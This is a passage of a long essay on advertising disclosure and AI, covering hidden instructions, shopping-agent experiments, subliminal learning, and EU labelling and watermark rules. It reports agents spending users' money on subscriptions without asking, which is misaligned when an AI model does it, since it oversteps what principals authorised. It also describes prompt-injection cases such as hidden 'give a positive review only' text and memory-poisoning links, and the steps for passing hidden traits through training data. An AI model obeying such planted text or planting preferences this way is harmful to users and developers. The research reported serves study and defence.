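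A concurring judge, Roopali Desai, doubted that buying a keyword should count as using a trademark, because the buyer never displays it. She thought metatags were different, since a company that puts a rival's name in its own code is in effect attaching the name to its product. So hidden text may still infringe a trademark in the western United States, but the claim belongs to the trademark's owner, not to a consumer who received a worse search result.

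### Instructions hidden from readers

A metatag could do little except move a page up or down in search results. Language models, by contrast, follow instructions, and they don't reliably distinguish their user's instructions from ones that someone else has put in a document. Putting instructions in a document for this purpose is called prompt injection.

In July 2025 the news outlet Nikkei Asia reported that 17 research papers contained hidden instructions telling AI systems to review them favourably. The lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries. The instructions were in white or tiny type and included phrases such as "give a positive review only". A human reviewer would not notice them on the page, but they remained in the file's text. The papers were preprints, which authors post publicly before peer review, so anyone could find the instructions by searching the text.

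A Waseda University professor who co-wrote one of the papers defended the practice as a check on "lazy reviewers" who let AI do their work, which many conferences prohibit. This defence has some merit, because the instruction could affect only a review that a machine had helped to write. But an instruction meant to expose AI use doesn't have to ask for praise, which also improves the paper's chances of acceptance.

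Companies have tried something similar with recommendations. In February 2026 Microsoft's security researchers described websites with a "Summarize with AI" button that opened the visitor's AI assistant with a request already filled in. Part of the request told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. The researchers examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found about 50 such requests from 31 legitimate companies. This count doesn't measure how often an assistant's later advice changed.

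If such an instruction works, the user later sees what looks like an ordinary recommendation, as with the paid recommendation for Fellmark boots. Here, though, the chatbot's operator has received no money and may not know that anyone has interfered, so a duty on the operator to label paid recommendations would not apply. Only the company that wrote the instruction has something to disclose, and the user may not know it was involved.

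Hidden text is easier to find than a perturbation in a picture, at least in principle. A program can compare the words in a page's code with the words on the screen and flag any that appear only in the code. It therefore has to read the code, which Storey and colleagues designed their ad blocker to ignore. But websites also hide text for good reasons, such as describing pictures to blind people who use screen readers.

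The experiments by Nitu and Mühle show how closely advertising can resemble these descriptions. On a copy of an Austrian newspaper's website, the researchers added off-screen text descriptions, which sighted visitors would not see, to banners that their agents had ignored. Agents built on three models then clicked on the banners in 29 of 30 runs. In another version, the researchers also hid the description from screen readers, so that no human visitor would normally encounter it. The agent built on Gemini 2.0 Flash still clicked every time, the one built on GPT-4o clicked in three of ten runs, and the one built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet never did.

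The researchers recommend off-screen text to advertisers who want agents to notice their ads. They present this as an accessibility measure, which is reasonable when the hidden words repeat what the banner conveys, but the technique doesn't ensure that they do. A banner could offer people a newspaper subscription while the hidden description promised agents a discount that doesn't exist, and a regulator who viewed the page in the normal way would see only the banner.

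### Agents as an audience for advertising

An AI agent that shops or books travel acts for a principal, the person or firm that gave it the task. The ads it encounters may be visible and properly labelled, but only the agent reads them because the principal isn't looking at the page.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested how AI agents choose products. They built an imitation online shop that displayed eight similar products in two rows of four, and asked an agent to buy one for a typical person. They generated 500 versions of the page for each of eight product categories, including toothpaste and washing machines. In each version they randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and randomly attached tags such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick". Because the tags were random, a difference in how often the agent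 chose tagged products must have come from the tags and not from the products' quality.

They analysed the choices with a conditional logit model, which gives each product j a score U and assumes that the agent chooses it with probability

P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Uₖ)

where the sum runs over all eight products. A tag adds a fixed amount β to a product's score. If the agent would otherwise choose the product with probability p, the tag changes this to p·exp(β) / (1 − p + p·exp(β)). For Claude Sonnet 4, the estimated β for "Sponsored" was −0.135, so a product with a 10% chance dropped to 8.9%.

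| Model | Untagged | "Sponsored" | "Overall Pick" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10% | 8.9% | 24.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 8.0% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 7.9% | 42.6% |

All three models were less likely to choose products tagged "Sponsored", which is the kind of caution an advertising label is supposed to prompt in people. But advertisers also pay for position, and position had a larger effect than the tag on two of the models. According to the same estimates, a product in the bottom row with a 10% chance of being chosen would rise to about 25% with Claude Sonnet 4 if its seller bought the place directly above, even after the penalty for the tag. The chance would rise to about 20% with GPT-4.1 and barely change with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling the models to ignore position did not help much.

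The agents' response to the "Overall Pick" tag is more worrying. The tag is the shop's own endorsement, and the agents trusted it without knowing how the shop had awarded it. A shop that wanted to steer agents towards a product would do better to endorse it than to sell a labelled ad for it.

These effects did not depend on how the page looked. Allouah and colleagues repeated the experiment without a web page, giving each agent only a ranked list of product data in the form programs exchange. The agents still favoured certain positions, and were still more likely to choose products labelled "Overall Pick" and less likely to choose those labelled "Sponsored". A disclosure can therefore influence an agent's decision even if no human sees it, as long as someone includes it in the data.

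Sellers can also write for agents. In another experiment, a second AI model rewrote one product's description to appeal to the shopping agent, under instructions not to invent features. This made no significant difference in three-quarters of the combinations of product category and shopping model. In the rest it produced large gains, up to 23.6 percentage points for an iPhone cover when Gemini was the shopping agent. The new description would not break any recognisability rule, because it was on the page for anyone to read and was obviously a seller's description of its own product. Yet a human shopper might not notice what made it effective.

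These models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. During the study, an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top. This is a reason not to rely on the exact figures, but it is also a concern for people who delegate their shopping, because an agent's biases can change suddenly without them noticing.

An agent can also pass an ad's content on to its principal without the label. In *Are AI Agents interacting with Online Ads?*, Stöckl and Nitu (2025) asked agents to book holidays on an imitation hotel site with a banner ad for a hotel in Paris. The researchers tracked ten terms from the banner. In its final answers, the agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet repeated on average 36% of them, compared with about 12% for the agents built on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Some terms were facts, such as the hotel's name and price, but others were selling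 points, such as a champagne reception. A principal who read about the champagne in the agent's answer would have had no reason to think it was advertising.

The agents could sometimes resist ads. When the researchers asked for a cheap holiday, the agents chose the cheapest hotel at least 90% of the time, whatever the banner offered. Nitu and Mühle likewise found that none of their agents accepted a cookie notice full of false urgency and dubious statistics.

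The researchers also asked the same agents to find and enter any competitions on the newspaper's site. The site offered a chance to win a trip to Jesolo in Italy, together with a discounted subscription. The agents built on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet bought a subscription in all ten trials, and the one built on Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in seven. The researchers had supplied card details and told the agents to sign up, but most people who send an assistant to enter a competition would expect it to ask before spending their money. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that pauses for confirmation at such steps, refused to do this kind of task.

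*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market, built by Microsoft researchers, in which the agent deals with another agent instead of a page or a list. Customers' assistants search for businesses and exchange messages with the businesses' agents, which can reply with proposals. The researchers tested whether the businesses' agents could distort the outcome through psychological persuasion, fake credentials or prompt injection. They also found that all the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as advantageous as a good one. A business could exploit this without deception by answering quickly, and the customer, who sees only the completed purchase, would not know that a better offer had arrived a moment later.

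### Traits that pass through training data

Training data is even further from the people it eventually affects. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described "subliminal learning", in which one language model acquires a trait from another through data that seems unrelated to that trait. Nature published the work in 2026.

The experiment uses two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) sets out the steps:

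1. Give the teacher a trait, for example by instructing it that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time.
2. Have it produce something unrelated, such as continuations of number sequences.
3. Filter out anything that refers to the trait, even subtly.
4. Train the student on what remains.

The student then tends to name the owl as its favourite animal, although its training data contained only numbers. In one of the original experiments, with GPT-4.1 nano, the share of answers naming the owl rose from 12% to over 60%. The effect also appears in answers longer than one word. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives the example of a student that learned from a teacher that favoured cats and replied, "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

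A short calculation shows why it matters that the teacher and student are copies of the same model. Let θ be the model's original parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and suppose the teacher's parameters differ from them by a small amount d. For any input, the teacher's output then differs from the original model's by roughly J·d, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters. The student starts at θ and takes one training step of size η to reduce half the squared difference between its output and the teacher's. That step changes its parameters by

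s = η·JᵀJ·d

The inner product s·d shows whether the student is moving in the same direction as the teacher did. It equals η‖J·d‖², which is never negative, so imitating the teacher can't move the student away from the teacher's change, and will usually move it closer, whatever the input was about. This would not be guaranteed if the student started from different parameters, because its J would be different.

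Cloud and colleagues proved a result of this kind, but only for one small step and a teacher whose parameters have changed. In most of the experiments, the teacher was just given an instruction. Later work has narrowed that gap. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), which extends the subject beyond language models, describes research in which such an instruction had much the same effect as adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activity, and the student learned a vector pointing in the same direction. Other researchers traced the transfer to a small number of tokens where teachers with different traits would have made different predictions. Excluding those tokens from training removed most of the effect.

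Number sequences generated by a model that prefers owls differ from subliminal advertising to people in that a person can see all of the data. But nobody can recognise the preference in it, so showing the data to a reader or a regulator would not reveal it. The filter in the third step does not help for the same reason.

It is uncertain how much this could matter outside the laboratory. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that the effect is a by-product of LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. If so, a developer could avoid it by training differently. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed seven traits through successive generations of models, each trained on the output of the last. The traits usually faded or held steady. In the rare runs where one grew stronger, the model's writing deteriorated. But the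 same paper cites evidence that ordinary prose can carry a trait between models with different architectures, which number sequences mostly failed to do. That would remove the main practical obstacle, because a company that wanted to spread a preference would no longer have to know which model its readers were training.

No experiment described here planted a preference for a paying advertiser. But the reproduction study used preferences for politicians and actors as well as animals, and there is no obvious reason why a preference for a brand should be harder to transfer than one for an actor.

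Existing defences tend to require knowing which trait to look for. One of them, inoculation prompting, adds the instruction that produced the trait to the training examples, so a developer who doesn't know about the trait can't use it. Another compares several datasets for the same task and suppresses any trait that only a minority of them carry. According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), this stops the model from expressing the trait but does not stop it from learning the trait from any one dataset. The paper investigates ways to discover traits that developers don't already know about.

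### The machine-to-machine exclusion in EU guidelines

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2026, requires providers of AI systems to mark AI-generated output so that software can identify it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) interpret this duty as existing for people's benefit. They exclude output that one machine sends only to another, as well as an agent's requests to websites and its reasoning steps. The law firm William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026) adds source code and intermediate output in closed production workflows to these exclusions, so that only the final output needs a mark. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice could decide otherwise.

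There is a good case for the exclusion. Marking is meant to stop people from mistaking synthetic content for something authentic, and that can't happen when a hotel's booking system processes a request for a double room. An agent may also generate thousands of words of reasoning and dozens of requests to complete one purchase, so marking everything would cost money and produce marks that nobody checks. Some of this output is too short to carry a mark. A booking request may consist of two dates and a number of guests, and altering any of them to embed a pattern would change the booking. If the agent deals with a person, a separate part of Article 50 requires it to disclose that it is an AI and whom it acts for.

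However, a person bears the result of what the machines send each other. Suppose someone asks an AI agent to book a hotel. The agent requests a list from a travel site, receives one with the sponsored hotels at the top, chooses the first and pays. The user, who may have paid too much, sees a confirmation. Every message that influenced the choice went from machine to machine, and a mark on the confirmation would show only that software had written it.

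The argument is strong, but it mostly supports a rule requiring disclosure of payment rather than of AI generation. Had the travel site marked its list as AI-generated, the agent would still have had no information about which hotels had paid for their places. The useful disclosure is the "Sponsored" tag, and Allouah and colleagues' experiment suggests that agents would take some account of it. Article 26 of the Digital Services Act already requires platforms to let each user identify ads, but it is unclear whether a platform can comply by identifying them to the user's agent, or whether it has any duty to the agent if the user never visits the site. Any proposal to extend disclosure to agents would have to settle both questions. The reasoning in the metatag case tends to support including agents, since the Court of Justice thought it irrelevant that a search engine stood between the advertiser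 and the customer.

For training data, the exclusion is harder to defend even on its own terms, because the recipient needs to know where the content came from. A developer who buys a million number sequences can't find a hidden preference by reading them. But the risk that a model trained on them will acquire one seems to be greatest when they were produced by a model with the same base. A mark would let the developer check for this only if it identified the model that produced the data, rather than just labelling the data "AI-generated".

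## Visible labels on AI-generated content

A mark that names the model behind a dataset may help a developer, but the public needs a visible one. Lawmakers have mostly chosen a label, such as a small "AI" in the corner of a picture. It looks much like the "Ad" label next to a search result, which discloses a commercial interest, but it shows only that the content was made with AI.

The origin of a picture helps someone decide whether to trust it only if pictures of that origin mislead more often than others. A shop that sells sofas online could illustrate one in any of four ways:

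| | Honest | Misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Made by people | A photograph of the sofa | A photograph of a better sofa |
| Made with AI | An accurate image of the sofa in an AI-generated living room | An AI-generated image with deeper cushions than the real sofa has |

A label on everything made with AI would cover the AI images in the bottom row, but a shopper wants to avoid the misleading images in the right-hand column. Suppose 5% of the photographs and 15% of the AI images are misleading. A shopper who sees the label then has a good reason to look more closely, but 85% of the labelled images would not be misleading, so rejecting them all would usually be a mistake. If 5% of both are misleading, the label doesn't help a shopper judge whether an image is misleading. In both cases, the photograph of the better sofa would carry no label, so shoppers would get no warning about it.

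The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, explains that labels are meant to inform people about artificial origin, not about "the trustworthiness of the content". But the EU doesn't require a label on everything made with AI, and its definition of a deepfake depends partly on whether the content would mislead people.

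### Telling people that they are talking to a machine

Article 50 of the AI Act divides its duties between the provider, which supplies an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it professionally. The duties to give information that people can see or hear are in Article 50(1), (4) and (5), separate from the duty in Article 50(2) to add marks for software. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which exclude machine-to-machine output, explain how the Commission interprets all of these duties. The Commission published them on 20 July 2026, less than two weeks before Article 50 began to apply.

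Under Article 50(1), providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. An exception applies when this is already obvious, judged by much the same standard as the average-consumer test in EU consumer law. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Show your work* (2026), there must be "almost no doubt left". A coding assistant available only to professional developers may qualify for the exception, but a chatbot on a shop's help page does not.

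One clear notice at the start of a conversation is usually enough, but calling the chatbot an "assistant" or displaying a banner that says "Services on this website use AI" is not. The Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as financial advice or AI companions. The system must also disclose that it is AI whenever somebody asks.

An AI agent that books a table or negotiates a contract with a person must disclose that it is an AI and also whom it is acting for. If the provider can't predict whether the agent will interact with people, the provider must design it to disclose that it is an AI wherever such interaction is reasonably likely.

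Of these rules, the duty to name the principal comes closest to requiring disclosure of an interest. It is legally fragile because it comes from the guidelines, which the Court of Justice need not follow, while Article 50(1) itself requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI system. The principal is also often not the party whose payment influences the agent. An agent that books a hotel for a customer would tell the receptionist the customer's name, but the duty would not require it to tell the customer that the hotel paid for its place on the list.

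The duty also has a gap where a person passes on what the AI wrote. Article 50(1) does not apply if people properly review the output and send it themselves as the main participants in the conversation. The Zurich researchers said they had read every comment before posting it on r/changemyview, and a marketing firm that did the same could argue that its staff were the main participants. The Commission warns that the mere possibility of human intervention doesn't remove the duty, but a firm whose staff approved each message would have a stronger case.

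### The four-part test for a deepfake

Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose deepfakes. The AI Act defines these as images, audio or video that AI has generated or altered, that resemble something existing (a person, object, place, entity or event), and that someone would wrongly take to be authentic or truthful. The Commission divides this definition into four criteria, all of which the content must meet:

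1. **Resemblance.** The content has a high level of similarity to its subject, though it need not be identical.
2. **Existence.** The subject exists, or plausibly could exist or could have existed.
3. **Type of subject.** It is a person, object, place, entity or event. Consumer goods count as objects, and animals count as entities.
4. **False appearance.** The content would wrongly strike someone as authentic or truthful.

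The Commission reads "existing" to include anything that could exist, so a picture of an invented woman meets the criterion but a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not. On this reading, almost any realistic picture meets the first three criteria, so most disputes will be about the fourth.

That criterion covers both inauthentic and untruthful content. Content is inauthentic if it isn't what it purports to be, as when a cloned voice passes for a presenter's own, and untruthful if what it shows is factually wrong. The deployer need not have intended to deceive anyone. The Commission also requires deployers to consider everyone they can foresee in the audience, rather than the average person. Content may therefore be a deepfake if children or elderly people would take it for real, even if most adults would not. This is stricter than both the test in Article 50(1) and the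 usual test in EU consumer law.

The duty applies only to deployers. Someone who makes a deepfake for purely personal, non-professional purposes is not a deployer. If a company commissions an advertisement and leaves the use of AI to its agency, only the agency is a deployer. Platforms are not deployers of deepfakes that their users upload, although the Digital Services Act lists prominent labels on such content among the measures that very large platforms can take against systemic risks.

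Deployers must use a label that people can perceive without a technical tool or special action, so a watermark that only software can read does not count. Article 50(5) also requires the information to be clear and distinguishable, and to reach each person no later than their first exposure to the content. The Commission does not accept a label that people could easily miss under normal viewing conditions. Experiments on how often people overlook ad labels suggest that many of those labels would fail this standard.

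### Product pictures and invented customers

Under the guidelines, an AI-generated picture of a product in an ad is a deepfake if it can mislead people about the product's appearance, characteristics or use, for instance by making it look more appealing than it is. A real car in front of an AI-generated landscape is not a deepfake, provided the ad is unlikely to mislead anyone about the car. A video of mice arguing about cheese is not a deepfake either. Colour correction and a new background chosen for aesthetic reasons usually make too little difference to matter.

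By the same reasoning, the accurate sofa in the imaginary living room probably needs no label, while the sofa with the improved cushions does. For product pictures, the EU's label therefore applies mainly to misleading AI images, not to the whole bottom row of the table. This makes the label more informative, but a seller who puts it on a product picture comes close to admitting that the picture could mislead. Advertising that misleads buyers about a product is often unlawful, and the Commission points out that disclosing a deepfake does not make unlawful content lawful. Dishonest sellers will leave the label off, and honest ones can fix the picture instead of labelling it.

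A label has some use when an AI-generated picture is inaccurate in a way that is unlikely to affect a purchase. The Commission treats false appearance as separate from deception under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which generally depends on whether a practice is likely to affect a purchase. For example, a picture might make a sofa's fabric look slightly glossier than it is without changing anyone's decision. A label would then give shoppers information that consumer law does not require, but the letters "AI" would not show them that the difference was in the fabric.

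The label works better for invented people. The guidelines give the example of a realistic synthetic influencer trying out a real product. Everything the video shows about the product may be accurate, but nobody tried it, and an AI label lets viewers work that out. Evidently artistic or fictional works may disclose deepfakes less obtrusively, for example in the credits. The Commission does not extend this treatment to the influencer or to a teleshopping video in which simulated customers use a product, but other ads may qualify if they are evidently fictional.

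EuroCommerce (2026), the European trade body for retailers and wholesalers, complained to the Commission in June that the draft rules covered routine content that deceives nobody, such as "generating an image of a living room to showcase a sofa". The example of the car seems to answer this complaint, but a retailer must still judge whether each picture could mislead anyone in a mixed audience, and the safest course is often to label everything. If many retailers do that, the label will again cover the whole bottom row, and shoppers will learn less from it.

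### Why most AI-written advertising needs no label

The rules for text are much narrower. Deployers must label AI-generated text only if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, public health or environmental protection. Product descriptions and advertising copy fall outside this rule unless they make claims about subjects like health, consumer safety or sustainability.

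The rule also doesn't cover a chatbot's answer to a single user, because nobody has published it. The paid recommendation for Fellmark boots therefore wouldn't need a label as AI-generated text, and only advertising law would require the operator to disclose the payment.

The boundary is less clear for campaigns that present facts. The law firm Bird & Bird's *When marketing meets GenAI* notes that ads that cite consumer surveys or problem statistics can often count as informing the public, so they might need a label if their subject is of public interest. The guidelines give the example of a lifestyle article, partly rewritten by AI, that compares the effects of diets on a disease.

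The publisher can still omit the label if a person has reviewed the text and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. The reviewer must have relevant knowledge and at least check the facts, so correcting the spelling is not enough. The responsible party's identity and contact details must be easy to find. The exception no longer applies if anyone uses AI to make substantive changes after the reviewer has approved the text.

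This exception is reasonable if the aim is accuracy, since readers have somebody to hold responsible whether a person or a model wrote the first draft. But it also means readers can't assume that a person wrote an unlabelled text. A company that already has an expert approve its health claims could publish thousands of AI-written articles without labelling any of them.

### The EU icons

Deployers may design their own label or use one of three free EU icons. The basic icon reads "AI", while "AI GENERATED" marks content made entirely by AI and "AI MODIFIED" marks existing content that AI has altered. Signatories of the code must place the label where no other element covers it, such as the top right corner of a picture. In a video, it must appear at the start and after any interruption. An audio deepfake normally begins with a spoken notice. Using an icon does not prove compliance (PPC Land,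 *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline*, 2026). Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Commission tested several icon designs on users in a number of EU countries, measuring whether people noticed and understood the icons, how authentic the content seemed, and trust. All the designs did well on noticeability, but those with a word such as "modified" did significantly better on both noticeability and clarity. The code gives no figures.

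Despite this result, the code requires only the letters "AI" and encourages the extra word. PPC Land, drawing on an analysis by Bird & Bird, suggests that copyright may be one reason. Calling a work "generated" could imply that it had no human author, and copyright law does not protect such works. Publishers' concern is understandable, but readers get the less informative label. AlgoSoc, a research programme that reviewed the evidence for the group working on this part of the code, concluded that a generic "AI-generated" label often leads people to misunderstand how the content was made.

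PPC Land cites research from 2026 in which readers trusted content less when a long disclosure named the tools and described the human oversight than when the disclosure was short. Lower trust might be the right response to some of that information, so testing whether disclosures help people judge content more accurately would be more useful to a regulator than testing whether people trust it.

### Labels in China, India and New York, and on Google

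China's rules cover more kinds of content and require more of platforms. Its Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since September 2025, cover text as well as pictures, audio and video. Platforms must check uploaded files for marks and tell viewers whether the content is AI-generated, possibly AI-generated or suspected of being so, depending on the evidence. The EU icons cannot show this uncertainty. A user can ask a Chinese provider for an unlabelled copy, but then becomes responsible for labelling it, and the provider must keep a record for at least six months.

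India amended its information technology rules in February 2026 to require prominent labels on realistic synthetic pictures, audio and video. The government dropped an earlier proposal for the label to cover at least a tenth of the picture. Large social media platforms must ask users whether their uploads are synthetic and use technical measures to check the answers, whereas the EU's rule on influencers has no such check.

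New York's law on synthetic performers, which took effect in June 2026, is far narrower. It applies to advertisements containing a computer-generated figure that seems to be a human performer but is not recognisable as any real one. Anyone who produces such an advertisement and knows that it contains a synthetic performer must disclose this conspicuously. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, which is trivial for a national campaign.

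Since November 2023, Google has required election advertisers to prominently disclose synthetic content that realistically but falsely depicts people or events, unless the alteration has no bearing on the ad's claims.

New York's label is easier to interpret because the law is narrow. A viewer who reads that an ad contains a synthetic performer knows that the person on screen doesn't exist, whereas the letters "AI" on a European ad could refer to the person, the voice or the product.

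### Do existing advertising rules suffice?

Advertising industry bodies mostly apply their existing rules to AI. The ASA has no general requirement to disclose AI use. In its guidance, it asks advertisers to consider whether an ad would mislead people who did not know AI was used, and whether disclosing it would correct that. The International Chamber of Commerce's 2024 code applies to ads made with AI as it does to any others, and the marketer remains responsible for them. The Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), an American trade body, published a disclosure framework in January 2026 that recommends a label when AI materially affects authenticity, identity or representation in a way that could mislead consumers, but not for routine production uses.

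The case for this approach is strong for product pictures. A rule against misleading ads covers the whole right-hand column of the table, including the photograph of the better sofa, which an AI label would not cover. It also requires the advertiser to correct or withdraw a misleading picture, whereas a label could leave it in place.

Rules against misleading ads often depend on somebody noticing the deception, so they work less well against invented people. A buyer will discover that the cushions are thin when the sofa arrives, but nothing in the delivery will reveal that the delighted customer in the ad never existed, so nobody is likely to complain. Dishonest advertisers can ignore a disclosure duty too, so it does not solve this problem by itself, but a regulator can enforce it without having to prove that the invented customer misled anyone.

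People may also want to know that content is AI-generated even where it doesn't mislead them, just as some want to recognise advertising so that they can skip it. This preference counts for little under the advertising bodies' tests, which depend only on whether the ad would mislead. Advertisers have a commercial reason to favour such tests, since some studies have found that engagement falls when content carries an AI label.

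### Whether labels change what people believe

Most experiments on AI labels concern news and politics, not advertising. One of the most careful is *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025). In July 2024, the researchers asked Americans to rate from 0 to 100 how strongly they supported one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, before and after reading a message in favour of it. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected any factual errors. They told a third of the participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told another third that a human policy expert had, and did not name an author to the rest.

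The final sample was 1,601 people. On average, the messages raised support by 9.74 points. Of the participants told that AI had written the message, 94.6% believed it, but they were persuaded about as much as anyone else. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). So if the label reduced persuasion at all, the reduction was probably less than a fifth of the message's total effect. The labels also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

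The comparison between AI and human authors is less conclusive. Messages credited to AI did about one point worse than those credited to a human expert, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among older participants, the gap was about three points and was significant. The comparison with unlabelled messages is more relevant, however, because human-written text would carry no label under most proposed laws.

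This result does not show that AI labels are useless. The researchers had removed the errors, so readers had no particular reason to discount the messages, and a label does no harm if it leaves an accurate argument as persuasive as before. The experiment did not test AI labels on misleading messages, the case that matters most to regulators. Its label also described the model as an "expert", which the EU icon does not do. The researchers deliberately chose issues on which few people had firm views.

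Earlier experiments often found that labels made people think less of AI-generated messages. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, describes one experiment in which people disliked vaccine messages labelled as AI-written, and another in which they found arguments less persuasive when they thought AI had written them.

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* reports that the penalty was minimal in a third study, which tailored messages to readers' personalities. The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Several asked people to rate a message, while Gallegos and colleagues measured whether it changed people's minds, and they cite evidence that the two don't always go together.

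Labels that lower people's opinion of content can do so for honest content too. Gallegos and colleagues cite an experiment by Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi in which people distrusted headlines labelled as AI-generated even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. Participants assumed that "AI-generated" meant AI had done all the work, which supports AlgoSoc's complaint about generic labels.

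Labelling some pictures as AI-generated may also lead viewers to infer that the others are genuine. Researchers at the German security institute CISPA and in Bochum studied AI labels on images through focus groups and a survey of more than 1,300 people in the United States and Europe. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) lists this study among several that question how well labels work. Among other problems, these studies report that people believe true claims less when they come with labelled AI content, and believe misleading AI content more when it has no label.

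The more deepfakes platforms label, the more a missing label should reassure viewers. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and experts examined 500 of them. Platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes on sensitive subjects that the experts identified, and these deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. The true labelled share may be lower, since the experts presumably missed some convincing fakes. The researchers also uploaded AI-generated content that still carried standard marks, and the platforms labelled 61% of it.

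Suppose 100 of 1,000 realistic posts are deepfakes and platforms label 33 of them. Of the 967 unlabelled posts, 67 are deepfakes, so a missing label should lower a viewer's estimate of the chance that a post is a deepfake only from 10% to 6.9%. If platforms labelled 95 of the 100, that chance would fall to about 0.6%, and viewers would be right to trust unlabelled posts much more. But this added trust would also make the five unlabelled deepfakes more convincing.

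When a label is wrong, viewers have little else to judge by. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), researchers showed people human and AI-generated faces for four seconds each and recorded their brain activity and eye movements. Some faces had a correct label in the bottom right corner and others an incorrect one. The researchers found no evidence that participants could reliably tell the two kinds of face apart by sight. When the label contradicted the face's real source, participants' responses fitted the label better than the source. A false "human-made" label could therefore help a deepfake pass as real more than having no label would, unless viewers could check the label without relying on their own eyes.

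## Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content

A viewer who doubts a label could check it against a mark, if the content has one and the viewer has software to read it. The European Union now requires far more content to carry a mark than a label. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires a signal that software can read, and people benefit only if somebody runs the right program and shows them the result. The advertising rule instead concerns what a person can see, and it helps ad-finding software only incidentally.

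If Facebook had removed the word "Sponsored" from its ads, any user could have seen that it was gone. But if an advertiser strips the machine-readable mark from an AI-generated picture, people can't notice the change because the picture looks the same as before. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, calls this kind of marking "Machine-Only Transparency". Even if a provider complies in full, a person who receives a marked picture from a friend is no better informed.

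### What needs a mark

The AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated" (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Systems launched since 2 August 2026 had to comply from the start, while those already on the EU market had until 2 December (Jarovsky, 2026). For this breach, small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the Act's two maximum fines, and large companies face the higher.

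The marking must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable", as far as technically feasible. Roughly, this means that software can find the marks, different companies' tools work together, the marks survive ordinary handling, and detectors make few mistakes. Providers may take cost and the state of the art into account.

The duty does not apply to systems that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input, so correcting grammar or converting a file to another format usually needs no mark. The boundary is hard to draw for pictures. DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) lists removing a blemish, adjusting the colour balance and sharpening a photograph with AI as examples, and notes that the output becomes synthetic at some point along this range.

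Article 50(2) makes no exception for advertising. An AI-written product description that needs no visible label still needs a mark, and so does an accurate picture of a sofa in an AI-generated living room. In principle, the marking rule covers most of the AI-made advertising that the labelling rules do not cover.

### Signed metadata, watermarks and registries

Signed metadata is a record attached to a file. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and its records are called Content Credentials. For an AI-generated picture, the process works roughly like this:

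1. The image generator writes a record stating that AI made the picture.
2. It calculates a hash, a short code that depends on the exact contents of the file, and adds this to the record.
3. It signs the record with a secret key that only the provider holds, and adds the time.
4. Anyone with C2PA software can later check the signature and recalculate the hash. If somebody has altered the picture or the record since the signing, the check fails.

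The signature exposes tampering with the record but can't prevent somebody from removing the record entirely. A screenshot copies the picture without the record, and converting or re-saving the file can also remove it.

A watermark is part of the content itself, so it survives the loss of the metadata, though heavy editing can destroy it. In a picture, it consists of slight changes to the pixels. These changes resemble the perturbations that hide ads from detectors, but they are meant to be detected.

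With fingerprinting and logging, the provider keeps the evidence and doesn't alter the file. In fingerprinting, the provider calculates a compact description of each output, similar to the average hash in the 2017 ad blocker, and stores it in a registry. A detector then calculates the fingerprint of a suspect file and looks for a match. In logging, the provider keeps a record of the outputs themselves. Nobody can remove a fingerprint from a picture, because the picture doesn't contain it. But both methods work only if the provider keeps its records and is willing to search them, and a log of everything users have generated puts their privacy at risk.

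| Technique | Where the evidence is | What it survives | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | In the file, beside the content | Copying the whole file | Screenshots, conversion, re-saving, pasting text elsewhere |
| Watermark | In the pixels, sound or choice of words | Loss of metadata, copying and pasting, light editing | Heavy editing; for text, also paraphrase and translation |
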